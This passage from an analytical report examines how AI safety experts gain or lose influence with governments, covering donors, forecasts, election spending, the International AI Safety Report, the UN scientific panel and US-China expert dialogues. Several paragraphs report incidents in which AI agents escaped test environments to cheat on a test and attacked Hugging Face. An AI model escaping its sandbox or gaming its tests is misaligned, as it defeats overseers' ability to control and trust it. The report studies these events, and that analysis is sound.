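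AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns for accountability in AI, considers the fellowships a direct channel of influence. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), notes that one fellow joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, before Schumer chose Heinrich to help lead on AI. This shows that the programme had access to an important office, but not that the fellow changed Heinrich's mind.

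The timing suggests that neither scandal much reduced safety experts' access to governments. They gained most of that access in the year after FTX collapsed. Biden signed his executive order, and Sunak opened the Bletchley summit, within three weeks of *Politico*'s report.

Critics have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same money, so officials evidently cannot infer from a donor's identity which way the advice is biased. In 2023 critics feared that the fellows would distract Congress from rules that would restrict AI companies. In 2026 the Trump adviser David Sacks accused groups linked to effective altruism of forming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants too many such rules (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

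Later critics also allege coordination. Crozier (2026) writes in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies fund organisations that warn about AI. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges a premeditated effort to exploit the Hugging Face attack. Much of its evidence is past jobs, donations and Effective Altruism Forum accounts, which show that people knew each other but not that they planned anything. OpenAI itself disclosed its agents' part in the attack, although its president was a major donor to the campaign against strict AI rules.

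A better reason for concern is that one donor funds so many of the people an official might consult. Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, adds that the next wave of this funding depends on AI companies going public. Donors whose wealth depends on those companies might be too lenient towards them, which is the reverse of what Sacks alleges.

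### Forecasts

Some well-known predictions about AI were premature. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still train them. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That did not happen across the software industry, though in 2026 he wrote that AI produced most of the code at the major AI companies.

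Other forecasts underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best score to be about 13 percent by June 2022, but it was about 50 percent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave AI a 9 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it a 2 percent chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

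These famous cases aren't a fair sample, but they suggest that forecasters have underestimated how soon AI would pass difficult tests and overestimated how soon it would change the world outside them. The record supports safety researchers' claim that capabilities are advancing quickly, and gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that effects take longer. It can't settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which depends on both the capabilities and their effects.

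At least one official has used safety experts' forecasting record against them. In August 2025 Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomer" story had been wrong because leading models were reaching similar abilities instead of one pulling far ahead of the rest. Most warnings that one model would pull ahead had not said it would happen by 2025, so he was treating an undated forecast as a failed one, which is easy to do when experts give no date.

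How much should an uneventful record reduce an official's trust? Suppose one scientist puts the risk of an accident at 10 percent a year and another puts it at 1 percent. Five years without an accident have a probability of 0.90⁵, or 59 percent, if the first is right, and 0.99⁵, or 95 percent, if the second is right. An official who at first trusted them equally should now give the first scientist a weight of

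0.59 / (0.59 + 0.95) ≈ 0.38.

After five quiet years, the official's combined estimate of the annual risk falls from 0.055 to about 0.044. Restraint was worthwhile above 0.05 in the earlier illustration, so this drop could reasonably change the decision. But the calculation assumes a constant risk. Safety researchers expect the risk to grow as systems become more capable, and if they are right, quiet years with weaker systems are less reassuring.

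### Thought experiments and real incidents

Loi and colleagues, like Narayanan and Kapoor, distrust probabilities of catastrophe that are not calculated from past cases. They also criticise the arithmetic of longtermism, in which even a 1 percent chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive now, however speculative that 1 percent is. This second criticism is fair when an argument depends on future generations, but it does not apply to every warning. The earlier illustration, for example, counts only losses to existing states and can still justify restraint.

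Critics of the experiments say that researchers contrive situations in which a model misbehaves and then read too much into the result. The Hugging Face attack weakens this criticism, because nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to carry it out. The agents escaped a test environment to try to cheat on the test, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Anthropic then reported that its own models had escaped test environments three times.

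Members of Congress responded to the attack within weeks. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, cited it when they introduced a bill requiring developers to build "kill switches" for their models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, used it to argue for more money for the government's testing institute. *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that in September a group of House members from both parties urged their leaders to act on "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) also describes proposals from both parties.

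This response is the best evidence that a lack of concrete cases had been holding some legislators back. Trump, however, was still calling the whole danger a hoax in September. The incidents support only part of what safety researchers claim. They show that a company can lose control of its agents, but cheating on a test is very different from seeking power over people. The public interest groups that asked Congress to investigate blamed OpenAI's own choices about objectives and safeguards. If they are right, the remedy might be to hold the company responsible, whether or not more capable systems would be uncontrollable.

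### A small world

Safety researchers have lost respect in universities because they debate one another on their own forums. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of the field as they would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The forum LessWrong publishes careful technical work next to posts on transhumanism, so an official who looks up an expert there may find both.

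The vocabulary can also put people off. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a forum post that sorts members of Congress by their public statements, calls Senator Pete Ricketts "AGI-pilled but not safety-pilled", meaning that he takes the prospect of very powerful AI seriously but worries only about losing the race to China. Even the word "existential" has caused disagreement. Tech Policy Press recounts that, at the time of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was "not existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with faked explicit photographs. She was asking officials to consider other harms as well, though, and her government signed the summit's declaration on catastrophic ones.

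The evidence that officials discounted AI safety experts because of their insularity is mostly anecdotal. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a senior official told Axios the White House had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because "Dario's a little too weird". But some safety experts had not tried to meet officials. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a first-person account from 2023, says that most of the people in AI governance its author asked had never spoken to congressional staff.

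Officials do have a good reason to care about insularity, which has nothing to do with manners. If *n* experts are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred experts are worth about two. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about nine. People who read the same forums, train in the same programmes and depend on the same donor probably share many errors, so a long list of signatures from one network should add little to an official's confidence. Agreement from outsiders should add more.

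The same reasoning applies to their critics, many of whom share an employer or investors. It also gives no reason to think the network's shared view is wrong. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist, told AFP at an effective altruism conference that without "those pioneers" nobody would take AI safety seriously today (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

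### "Doomers" and election money

In September 2026 the Trump administration began to attack effective altruism by name. In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) describes a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy, and the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Curi and Caputo obtained a memo circulating in the White House in which an outside political adviser wrote that the movement puts "shrimp over families". Some effective altruists do work on shrimp welfare, but that has no bearing on whether AI agents can escape from a test.

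The effective altruism movement is easy to attack on partisan grounds. Forlini's *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) reports that about 70 percent of its members leaned left in a 2024 survey. Yet concern about AI does not divide neatly by party. Hatz and colleagues found that Republican and Democratic local officials expected similar harms from AI but disagreed more about policy. Republican support for regulating AI rose from 43 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in 2023.

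These attacks came about 20 months after Trump revoked Biden's order, so they can't explain why safety experts lost access in Washington in 2025. The attacks may have reassured officials who had already made up their minds, but they did not calm the public. Forlini cites a poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

Some safety advocates found it easier to see legislators that month. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi quotes Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares had arranged to meet one member of Congress, but about six came through the room to ask questions. The newsletter is sympathetic to Soares, and politicians who ask questions may still do nothing.

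Industry figures also used money against supporters of regulation. Leading the Future, a political funding network, launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and some of the company's investors. Public First, whose donors include Amodei, formed a few months later to oppose it. Their largest contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, was a candidate. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race.

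The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, with two races still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on the Bores race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
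| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

AI money alone does not explain Bores's defeat, because his supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents in this contest. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so the success rates are not comparable. Its help also did not guarantee that candidates would agree with it. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state rules that its funders oppose.

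The threat of such spending may still have kept some legislators quiet, which would be hard to detect. By November, though, two thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than the industry's money.

### The cost of the advice

Officials can believe safety researchers' warnings about AI and still reject the proposed remedy for economic or strategic reasons. Forlini reports that the administration feared losing ground to China and worried that a slowdown might bring down a stock market that AI shares had lifted.

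In September 2026, Trump rejected a slowdown in AI development even though Altman and Musk supported Amodei's call to pace it. His response is a rough test of whether the messenger or the message mattered more. Neither Altman nor Musk is a typical effective altruist, and Musk spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections. If Trump had objected mainly to the effective altruism movement, their support should have helped.

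Officials who accept the danger also tend to choose modest measures. The proposals by Lieu, Moran and Obernolte would provide shut-down mechanisms and more testing, but would not stop anyone from building a more powerful model. In London, Burnham repeated his scientists' warning about loss of control but did not announce a binding law. In Hatz and colleagues' survey of local officials, 72 percent favoured rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, while 58 percent opposed a universal basic income, the most expensive policy listed. The survey had no question about a pause, but its results are consistent with a preference for modest measures.

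### What the experts could change

Only some of the objections give officials a reason to doubt safety experts' warnings, and only some are objections the experts could do anything about.

| Objection | Reason to doubt the warnings? | Evidence that it moved officials | Could experts change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | Some, if shared funding leads to shared errors | Little in 2023; critics used it in 2026 | Partly, by finding more varied funding |
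| Forecasts | Yes, when dated predictions fail | Sacks cited it | Yes, by publishing forecasts that others can score |
| Evidence | Yes, though less since July 2026 | Many legislators acted after the incidents | Yes, through independent tests |
| Insularity | Some, for the same reason as donors | Anecdotes | Yes |
| Labels and campaigns | No | Unclear | Hardly at all |
| Cost | No | The strongest, from what officials accept and refuse | Only by designing cheaper measures |

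Better science would therefore remove the most reasonable objections, but not the one that seems to matter most. Cheaper measures might win more support, but they may not be enough if the danger is as great as some researchers believe.

Legislators could also rely less on reputation and labels. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment to explain technical questions to its members, but abolished it in the 1990s. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* argues that lobbyists, companies and outside groups now fill the gap, and suggests rebuilding the office or paying for more committee staff. With their own experts, members could check whether a test was sound before considering who had paid for it.

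## Should AI scientists give neutral advice or campaign?

In October 2025 Yoshua Bengio signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at almost every mental task. At the time, he was chairing the *International AI Safety Report*, which does not recommend policy. Four months later the United Nations appointed him to a scientific panel that is also not supposed to recommend policy. Scientists who advise governments have long disagreed about whether the same person should both assess the evidence and campaign.

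### Four roles for an expert

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles experts can play in policy. The examples in the last column apply his roles to AI.

| Role | What the expert does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes research without regard to its use | Publishes a study of deception in AI models and leaves it there |
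| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions from decision makers | Tells a minister whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen |
| Issue advocate | Tries to narrow the choice, often to one policy | Signs a call for a ban |
| Honest broker | Clarifies or widens the range of options | Explains what would probably follow from a ban, compulsory testing or no new law |

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Pielke argues that pure scientists and arbiters are most useful when people share goals and the facts are fairly certain. If a tornado is approaching, for example, everyone in the building wants to survive, so a meteorologist need only say where it is heading. But people who disagree about abortion have different values, and no measurement would settle the matter. In cases like this, or when the facts are uncertain, he argues that experts who want to contribute must choose between advocating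 and broking.

Scientists' choice between advising and campaigning also reflects a view of democracy, as a review in American Scientist explains. Pielke names one view after James Madison, in which experts compete for influence like any other interest group, and another after E. E. Schattschneider, in which experts help the public by clarifying its options.

Pielke considers open advocacy essential to a healthy democracy but objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which experts present a policy preference as if it followed from science alone. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology, he has accused the UN's climate panel of this. He also thinks that an individual can rarely act as an arbiter or broker on a contested subject, and that committees do it better.

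Almost nobody wants to lose control over AI, just as almost nobody wants to be hit by a tornado. But scientists disagree about how likely loss of control is, and precautions would cost some companies and countries far more than others. Scientists who advise on those precautions therefore need to act as brokers or open advocates.

### Can advice be neutral?

Some philosophers argue that scientists cannot keep values out of their findings. Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Heather Douglas later developed this argument and applied it to scientific advice.

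The earlier illustration, in which a state loses 200 from an accident and 10 from restraint, shows why this matters. Suppose a panel calls the danger of an accident established only when the probability is at least 0.95. If its members put the probability at 0.60, they will report that the danger is not established. A minister who then does nothing accepts an expected loss of 120 to avoid a loss of 10. Although the panel has recommended nothing, its standard of proof avoids false alarms at the risk of missing real dangers.

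Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to others. That would work in this case, because the minister could compare 0.60 with the threshold of 0.05. It works less well for AI, since researchers have no agreed way to calculate such a probability. They must also decide which dangers to study. Panels therefore cannot be perfectly neutral, but they can be more neutral if they publish their standard of proof, which lets the minister apply a different one.

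### What campaigning does to trust

Experiments suggest that advocacy does not always reduce trust in scientists. Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts by him. Some posts only gave information, while others urged action. Participants found him about equally credible after five of the six posts, including one calling for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. They found him less credible when he called for more nuclear plants. None of the posts significantly changed trust in climate scientists generally.

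Beall and colleagues (2017) tested how advocacy affected a scientist's credibility among 2,453 Americans, using four topics that included flu and marijuana. Advocacy again affected credibility in some cases but not in others.

Supporting a candidate seems riskier than supporting a policy. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. In an experiment with 4,260 Americans the following summer, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang told some participants about the endorsement. He reported in 2023 that this greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*, made them less likely to request its articles on vaccines, and lowered their trust in scientists generally. Biden supporters' trust in the journal rose little or not at all, and the endorsement hardly changed anyone's opinion of the candidates. *Nature*'s editors replied that they would still endorse candidates when the occasion demanded it.

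Alabrese and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with individual academics. They showed fictional profiles of academics with different political posts on Twitter to about 3,700 Americans. Participants found neutral academics the most credible, and credibility fell as the posts became more partisan in either direction.

The later studies used new designs, so they extend the earlier results but don't strictly replicate them. Together, the studies suggest that scientists who take a side lose trust mainly among people who oppose that side. None of the experiments was about AI or tested officials, who can question a scientist at length. Concern about AI crosses party lines, so AI scientists have probably lost little trust through advocacy so far, though the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruists could change that.

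People also say in surveys that they accept advocacy in principle. In a survey of almost 72,000 people in 68 countries, only 23 percent thought that scientists should not advocate particular policies (Cologna et al., 2025), though respondents may have been imagining policies they liked.

### The International AI Safety Report

After governments backed the *International AI Safety Report* at Bletchley, Britain commissioned Bengio to deliver it. Britain agreed with the other participating countries to provide the secretariat until they find a permanent international home for it (UK government, 2025).

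More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate representatives to an Expert Advisory Panel. These representatives comment on drafts, as do companies and civil society groups, but the writers decide what to change and Bengio has ultimate responsibility. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list China but not the United States among the nominating countries.

The International AI Safety Report deals with disagreement mostly by describing a range of possibilities. For example, it treats a slowdown in AI progress, continued progress at the recent pace and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030. It does not identify which contributors expect which outcome. Its senior advisers include both Hinton and Narayanan, who disagree about much of the subject. A disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual, including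 the chair.

The report's stated purpose is to inform decisions, and neither the writers nor the advisory panel endorses a policy. This probably makes it easier for governments as different as China's and Ukraine's to take part. It also puts the writers between two of Pielke's roles. They answer factual questions, as arbiters do, and describe ways of managing risk without ranking them, as brokers do.

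The 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks appears slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. This describes the problem fairly, but a minister cannot tell from it which mistake is worse. In the earlier calculation about waiting, the answer depended on how much of the risk would arrive before the research was finished, and the 2026 edition does not estimate this.

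The International AI Safety Report is less neutral in its choice of subject than in its treatment of it. The first edition, in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the second concentrates on risks from the most capable systems. Bengio and his colleagues explain that they consulted widely, that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high, and that the UN's panel would cover wider concerns. These are good reasons, but an ethics researcher could reasonably see the narrower focus as taking a side, because the first international assessment of AI now concentrates on the dangers that safety researchers put first.

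### The UN panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The resolution excludes military AI and asks for an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The United Nations chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve for three years in a personal capacity (United Nations, 2026).

The United States forced a recorded vote on the appointments in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of the Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Later that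 month, Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told the New Delhi summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Touts Panel for 'Human Control' of AI at Global Summit*.

This opposition came before the panel had met, so it could not have been a reaction to anything the panel wrote. The Trump administration objected to the UN having any role, and the panel could not address that objection by promising to be neutral. Two Americans sit on the panel despite the administration's objection.

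The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July. It warned that reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also reported that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 percent. But its members admitted that they could not draw confident conclusions about jobs, about productivity across whole economies, or about how far AI increases the risk of a deliberate pandemic.

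The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Yet the panel's report does contain some advice. The panel called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. It also suggested that a Global Fund on AI, proposed by the UN Secretary-General, might help countries pool resources.

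Both ideas would enlarge the UN's role. UN agencies supplied the rapporteurs, and the UN's technology office coordinates the secretariat, a job governments had not wanted to give it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. These roles do not show that UN staff inserted the ideas, since the panel had full control of the text. But the panel had also written that there was little evidence on how well AI governance works, which makes these suggestions hard to present as scientific findings. They are mild examples of what Pielke calls stealth advocacy.

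Other critics question the panel's independence from industry. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel has not made clear what it means by independence or how it secures it.

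### Who approves the words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model for such bodies, gives governments much more control. Scientists write its long reports, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while the authors check that the wording still matches the evidence.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | Climate panel |
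|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in choosing experts | Nominate the advisory panel | Appoint the members through the General Assembly | Nominate authors |
| Final control of the summary | Chair and writers | Panel members | Governments, line by line |
| Interval between main reports | About a year | One year | Six to seven years |

Line-by-line approval makes a summary harder for governments to disown, because their own delegates accepted each sentence. It also lets them remove findings they dislike. In Berlin in 2014, delegates deleted figures showing emissions by country income group. Approval did not commit governments to act, as the weakness of climate agreements shows.

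Developing countries wanted governments to have some oversight of the UN's AI panel, but richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council would review the panel's report and could add footnotes, so that governments could record objections without deleting anything.

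The present arrangement is probably better for AI than the climate panel's. A six-year process would produce reports on systems that nobody still uses, and the United States, which hosts most of the leading developers, could block sentences about them. Under the present arrangement, however, no government has committed to the findings, so each can use the parts that suit it.

### What governments did with the report in Geneva

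The panel presented its report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The European Commission's representative said a credible, independent scientific baseline was needed. The American speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth.

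The diplomats who chaired the dialogue concluded that countries must build capacity, not merely gain access to AI, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The panel had made the same distinction. But governments had already ranked capacity-building first in consultations before the meeting, while most other groups ranked safety first. Governments may therefore have found support in the panel's report for a priority they already held.

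Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion without naming the speakers. Some participants thought the report had helped widen the UN's attention beyond capacity to safety and security. Others found the dialogue abstract, and it produced no commitment to restrain AI.

The panel had written that by the time evidence exists, it might be too late to act. Secretary-General António Guterres drew the firmest conclusion, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). His advice may be right, but it settles a dilemma that the scientists had left open. Even when a panel avoids prescribing a policy, a politician can turn its report into a prescription within hours.

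### Bengio's several roles

Bengio had already signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and supported California's SB 1047. In 2025 he joined two further appeals.

Ressa presented the first of them, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, at the UN General Assembly in September, five months before her appointment to the panel. More than 200 prominent people, including Hinton and Bengio, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable limits that AI must never cross. They left the choice of limits to governments. The Future of Life Institute published the second, the Statement on Superintelligence, a month later. Its signatories included Hinton, Russell, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. They called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it.

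These appeals go much further than the assessments, and further than the Singapore reports, which treated red lines as a research problem. They are also clearer about what governments should do than most letters from company researchers. They are legitimate by Pielke's standard because nobody could mistake them for neutral reviews of the evidence.

It is harder to tell whether Bengio's opinions affected the assessments. The safety report describes the downsides of acting too early as well as those of waiting. The UN panel covers health, languages and children's rights alongside loss of control. But the panel also wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. In the press release, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio similarly said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable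 AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

Both statements are true, but few technologies come with such a guarantee. How much assurance to demand is a value judgment of the kind Rudner described. Forty members from every region shared responsibility for the panel's wording, so the wording was not Bengio's alone.

His position also makes the two assessments less independent. The UN panel cites the safety report as its source for the evidence dilemma, and two of the panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were also senior advisers to that report. A minister who finds the same warning in both should not count it as two separate confirmations.

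### Separate the roles or speak out?

The best argument for separating the roles is that officials need an assessment they can trust even if they oppose the chair's preferred policy. Zhang's experiment suggests that opponents are the most likely to stop listening. If governments adopted the ban proposed in the superintelligence statement, somebody would have to decide when scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, and the two bodies Bengio leads are obvious candidates. A government that wanted to end the ban could then object that Bengio had campaigned for it.

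Separating advice from campaigning would also have drawbacks. Many of the scientists who know most about the risks have already taken public positions on policy, and a rule against appointing them would favour people who have said little. Companies would continue to lobby while scientific advisers stayed neutral. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* asks whether scientists who believe that inaction endangers society are morally obliged to promote a remedy. A scientist who reports only the wind speed of an approaching tornado leaves out the most useful advice, which is to take shelter.

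A scientist who says only true things can still mislead people by staying silent. Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that a scientist is privately alarmed. If alarmed scientists speak out 80 percent of the time and others never do, silence should lower the official's estimate from 50 percent to about 17 percent. But if a public rule forbids every member of a panel to campaign, the official learns nothing from silence, and the estimate should stay at 50 percent. Silence under a known rule of neutrality is therefore less misleading than silence scientists choose for themselves.

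This supports a limited separation, in which chairs could stop campaigning during their term and resume afterwards, while other members could continue to advocate openly. Bengio's campaigns would lose an eminent supporter for a few years, but hundreds of other scientists have signed the same appeals. The rule would not win over the Trump administration, which opposed the UN panel for other reasons, but it might help with undecided governments.

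It would help if scientific panels disclosed their disagreements, whether or not their chairs campaign. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Britain's representative asked its members to agree on how they would handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure. The preliminary report states that members broadly agree and that none need endorse every point, but it does not identify the points on which they disagree. If the next report does, governments can see how far Bengio's views differ from his colleagues'.

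## Do ties between researchers in rival countries help governments cooperate?

Scientists in the United States and China also deal with each other outside UN panels. They write papers together, take jobs in each other's countries and meet privately to discuss what their governments should do. Haas expected ideas to spread between states through colleagues like these. The two governments have now held official talks on AI and agreed on a few sentences about human control, so it is possible to examine whether the scientists played a part in either.

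### How close are the ties?

American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Stanford's AI Index reported in 2023 that the number of joint papers had roughly quadrupled since 2010 but grew by only 2.1 percent between 2020 and 2021. Joint work is a small share of papers at the top conferences. Will Knight of *WIRED* found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference (2.7 percent) had authors at institutions in both countries, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3 percent) the year before.

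These counts miss people who have moved. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Most of them seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working in the United States in 2019, and 87 were still there in 2025. But fewer of their successors may be moving to the United States. MacroPolo found that the share of leading researchers working in China rose from 11 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2022. The Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work.

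The American and Chinese governments have both made contact between their researchers harder. In 2020 Trump barred graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that help China's army acquire technology. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, though Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 of them. NeurIPS opened a second site in Mexico City that year, partly because some researchers could not get American visas. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers to avoid the United States. In 2019 sanctions led the engineering society IEEE to stop Huawei employees from reviewing papers, but it reversed the decision within days after Chinese scientists protested.

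Company secrecy limits what researchers can exchange when they meet. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published almost nothing about how it built the model, citing competition as well as safety. Models that anyone can download partly make up for this, because scientists in both countries can run the same experiment on the same system. But they can do so without ever speaking to each other, so using the same model is poor evidence that they have ties.

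Ties in AI safety are much weaker. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American safety researchers, and remained the largest through 2022. But a large majority of American safety papers had no foreign co-author. The data end before most of the field's growth, so they may not describe it now.

### From acquaintance to policy

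A tie between researchers can help governments cooperate only if it gives officials something they lacked. A joint paper on image recognition, for example, has no obvious effect on either government.

Ties between researchers may give governments a common vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who proposes talks on AI *anquan* could mean AI systems escaping human control, foreign spying or chatbots producing subversive content. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts from rival states) on AI and national security since 2019. They have produced a joint glossary of AI terms.

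Personal trust is harder to observe. The *Financial Times* reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023. An American who has argued with a Chinese colleague for years can judge whether that colleague's fear of losing control of AI is genuine. An official can hardly learn this from a prepared speech. But the judgement helps governments cooperate only if the American reports it to someone in government who listens.

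Scientists may also work out an idea before leaders want it, as the Pugwash participants did with sealed seismic recorders. Unofficial talks on AI can probably help most in this way, because officials who suddenly decide to negotiate have little time to invent ways of checking an agreement.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known unofficial talks are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua began in 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises them. Participants have included Hinton, the policy scholar Xue Lan, the AI researcher Zeng Yi and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Participants issued a statement at each of the first four meetings.

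| Meeting | What participants asked for | Closest official text |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Registration of powerful models; a third of AI research budgets for safety | Reporting duty in Biden's executive order |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines, including no self-copying without human approval and no help with weapons of mass destruction | Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 |
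| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency preparedness agreements; joint research on verification | US-China incident channel, September 2026 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Proof of safety from developers; red lines that others can verify | Xi's remarks on human control, November 2026 |

The third column shows resemblance, which does not prove influence. Biden's order came out too soon after the Ditchley meeting for the participants to have inspired it. The Beijing participants could have influenced the Seoul statement. They said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance", and two months later ministers in Seoul listed self-replication without "explicit human approval or permission" among the severe risks.

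The similar wording suggests a connection, but evaluators in Britain and the United States were already testing models for self-replication, so both groups may have taken the idea from them. The ministers also described a risk, whereas the scientists had asked for a prohibition. China did not sign the Seoul statement, although its government was the one the Beijing meeting was best placed to reach. The organisers say participants discussed their proposals with senior Chinese officials at the end of that meeting. This shows that the scientists had access to the government, but what the officials said is not public.

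### Routes to the Chinese government

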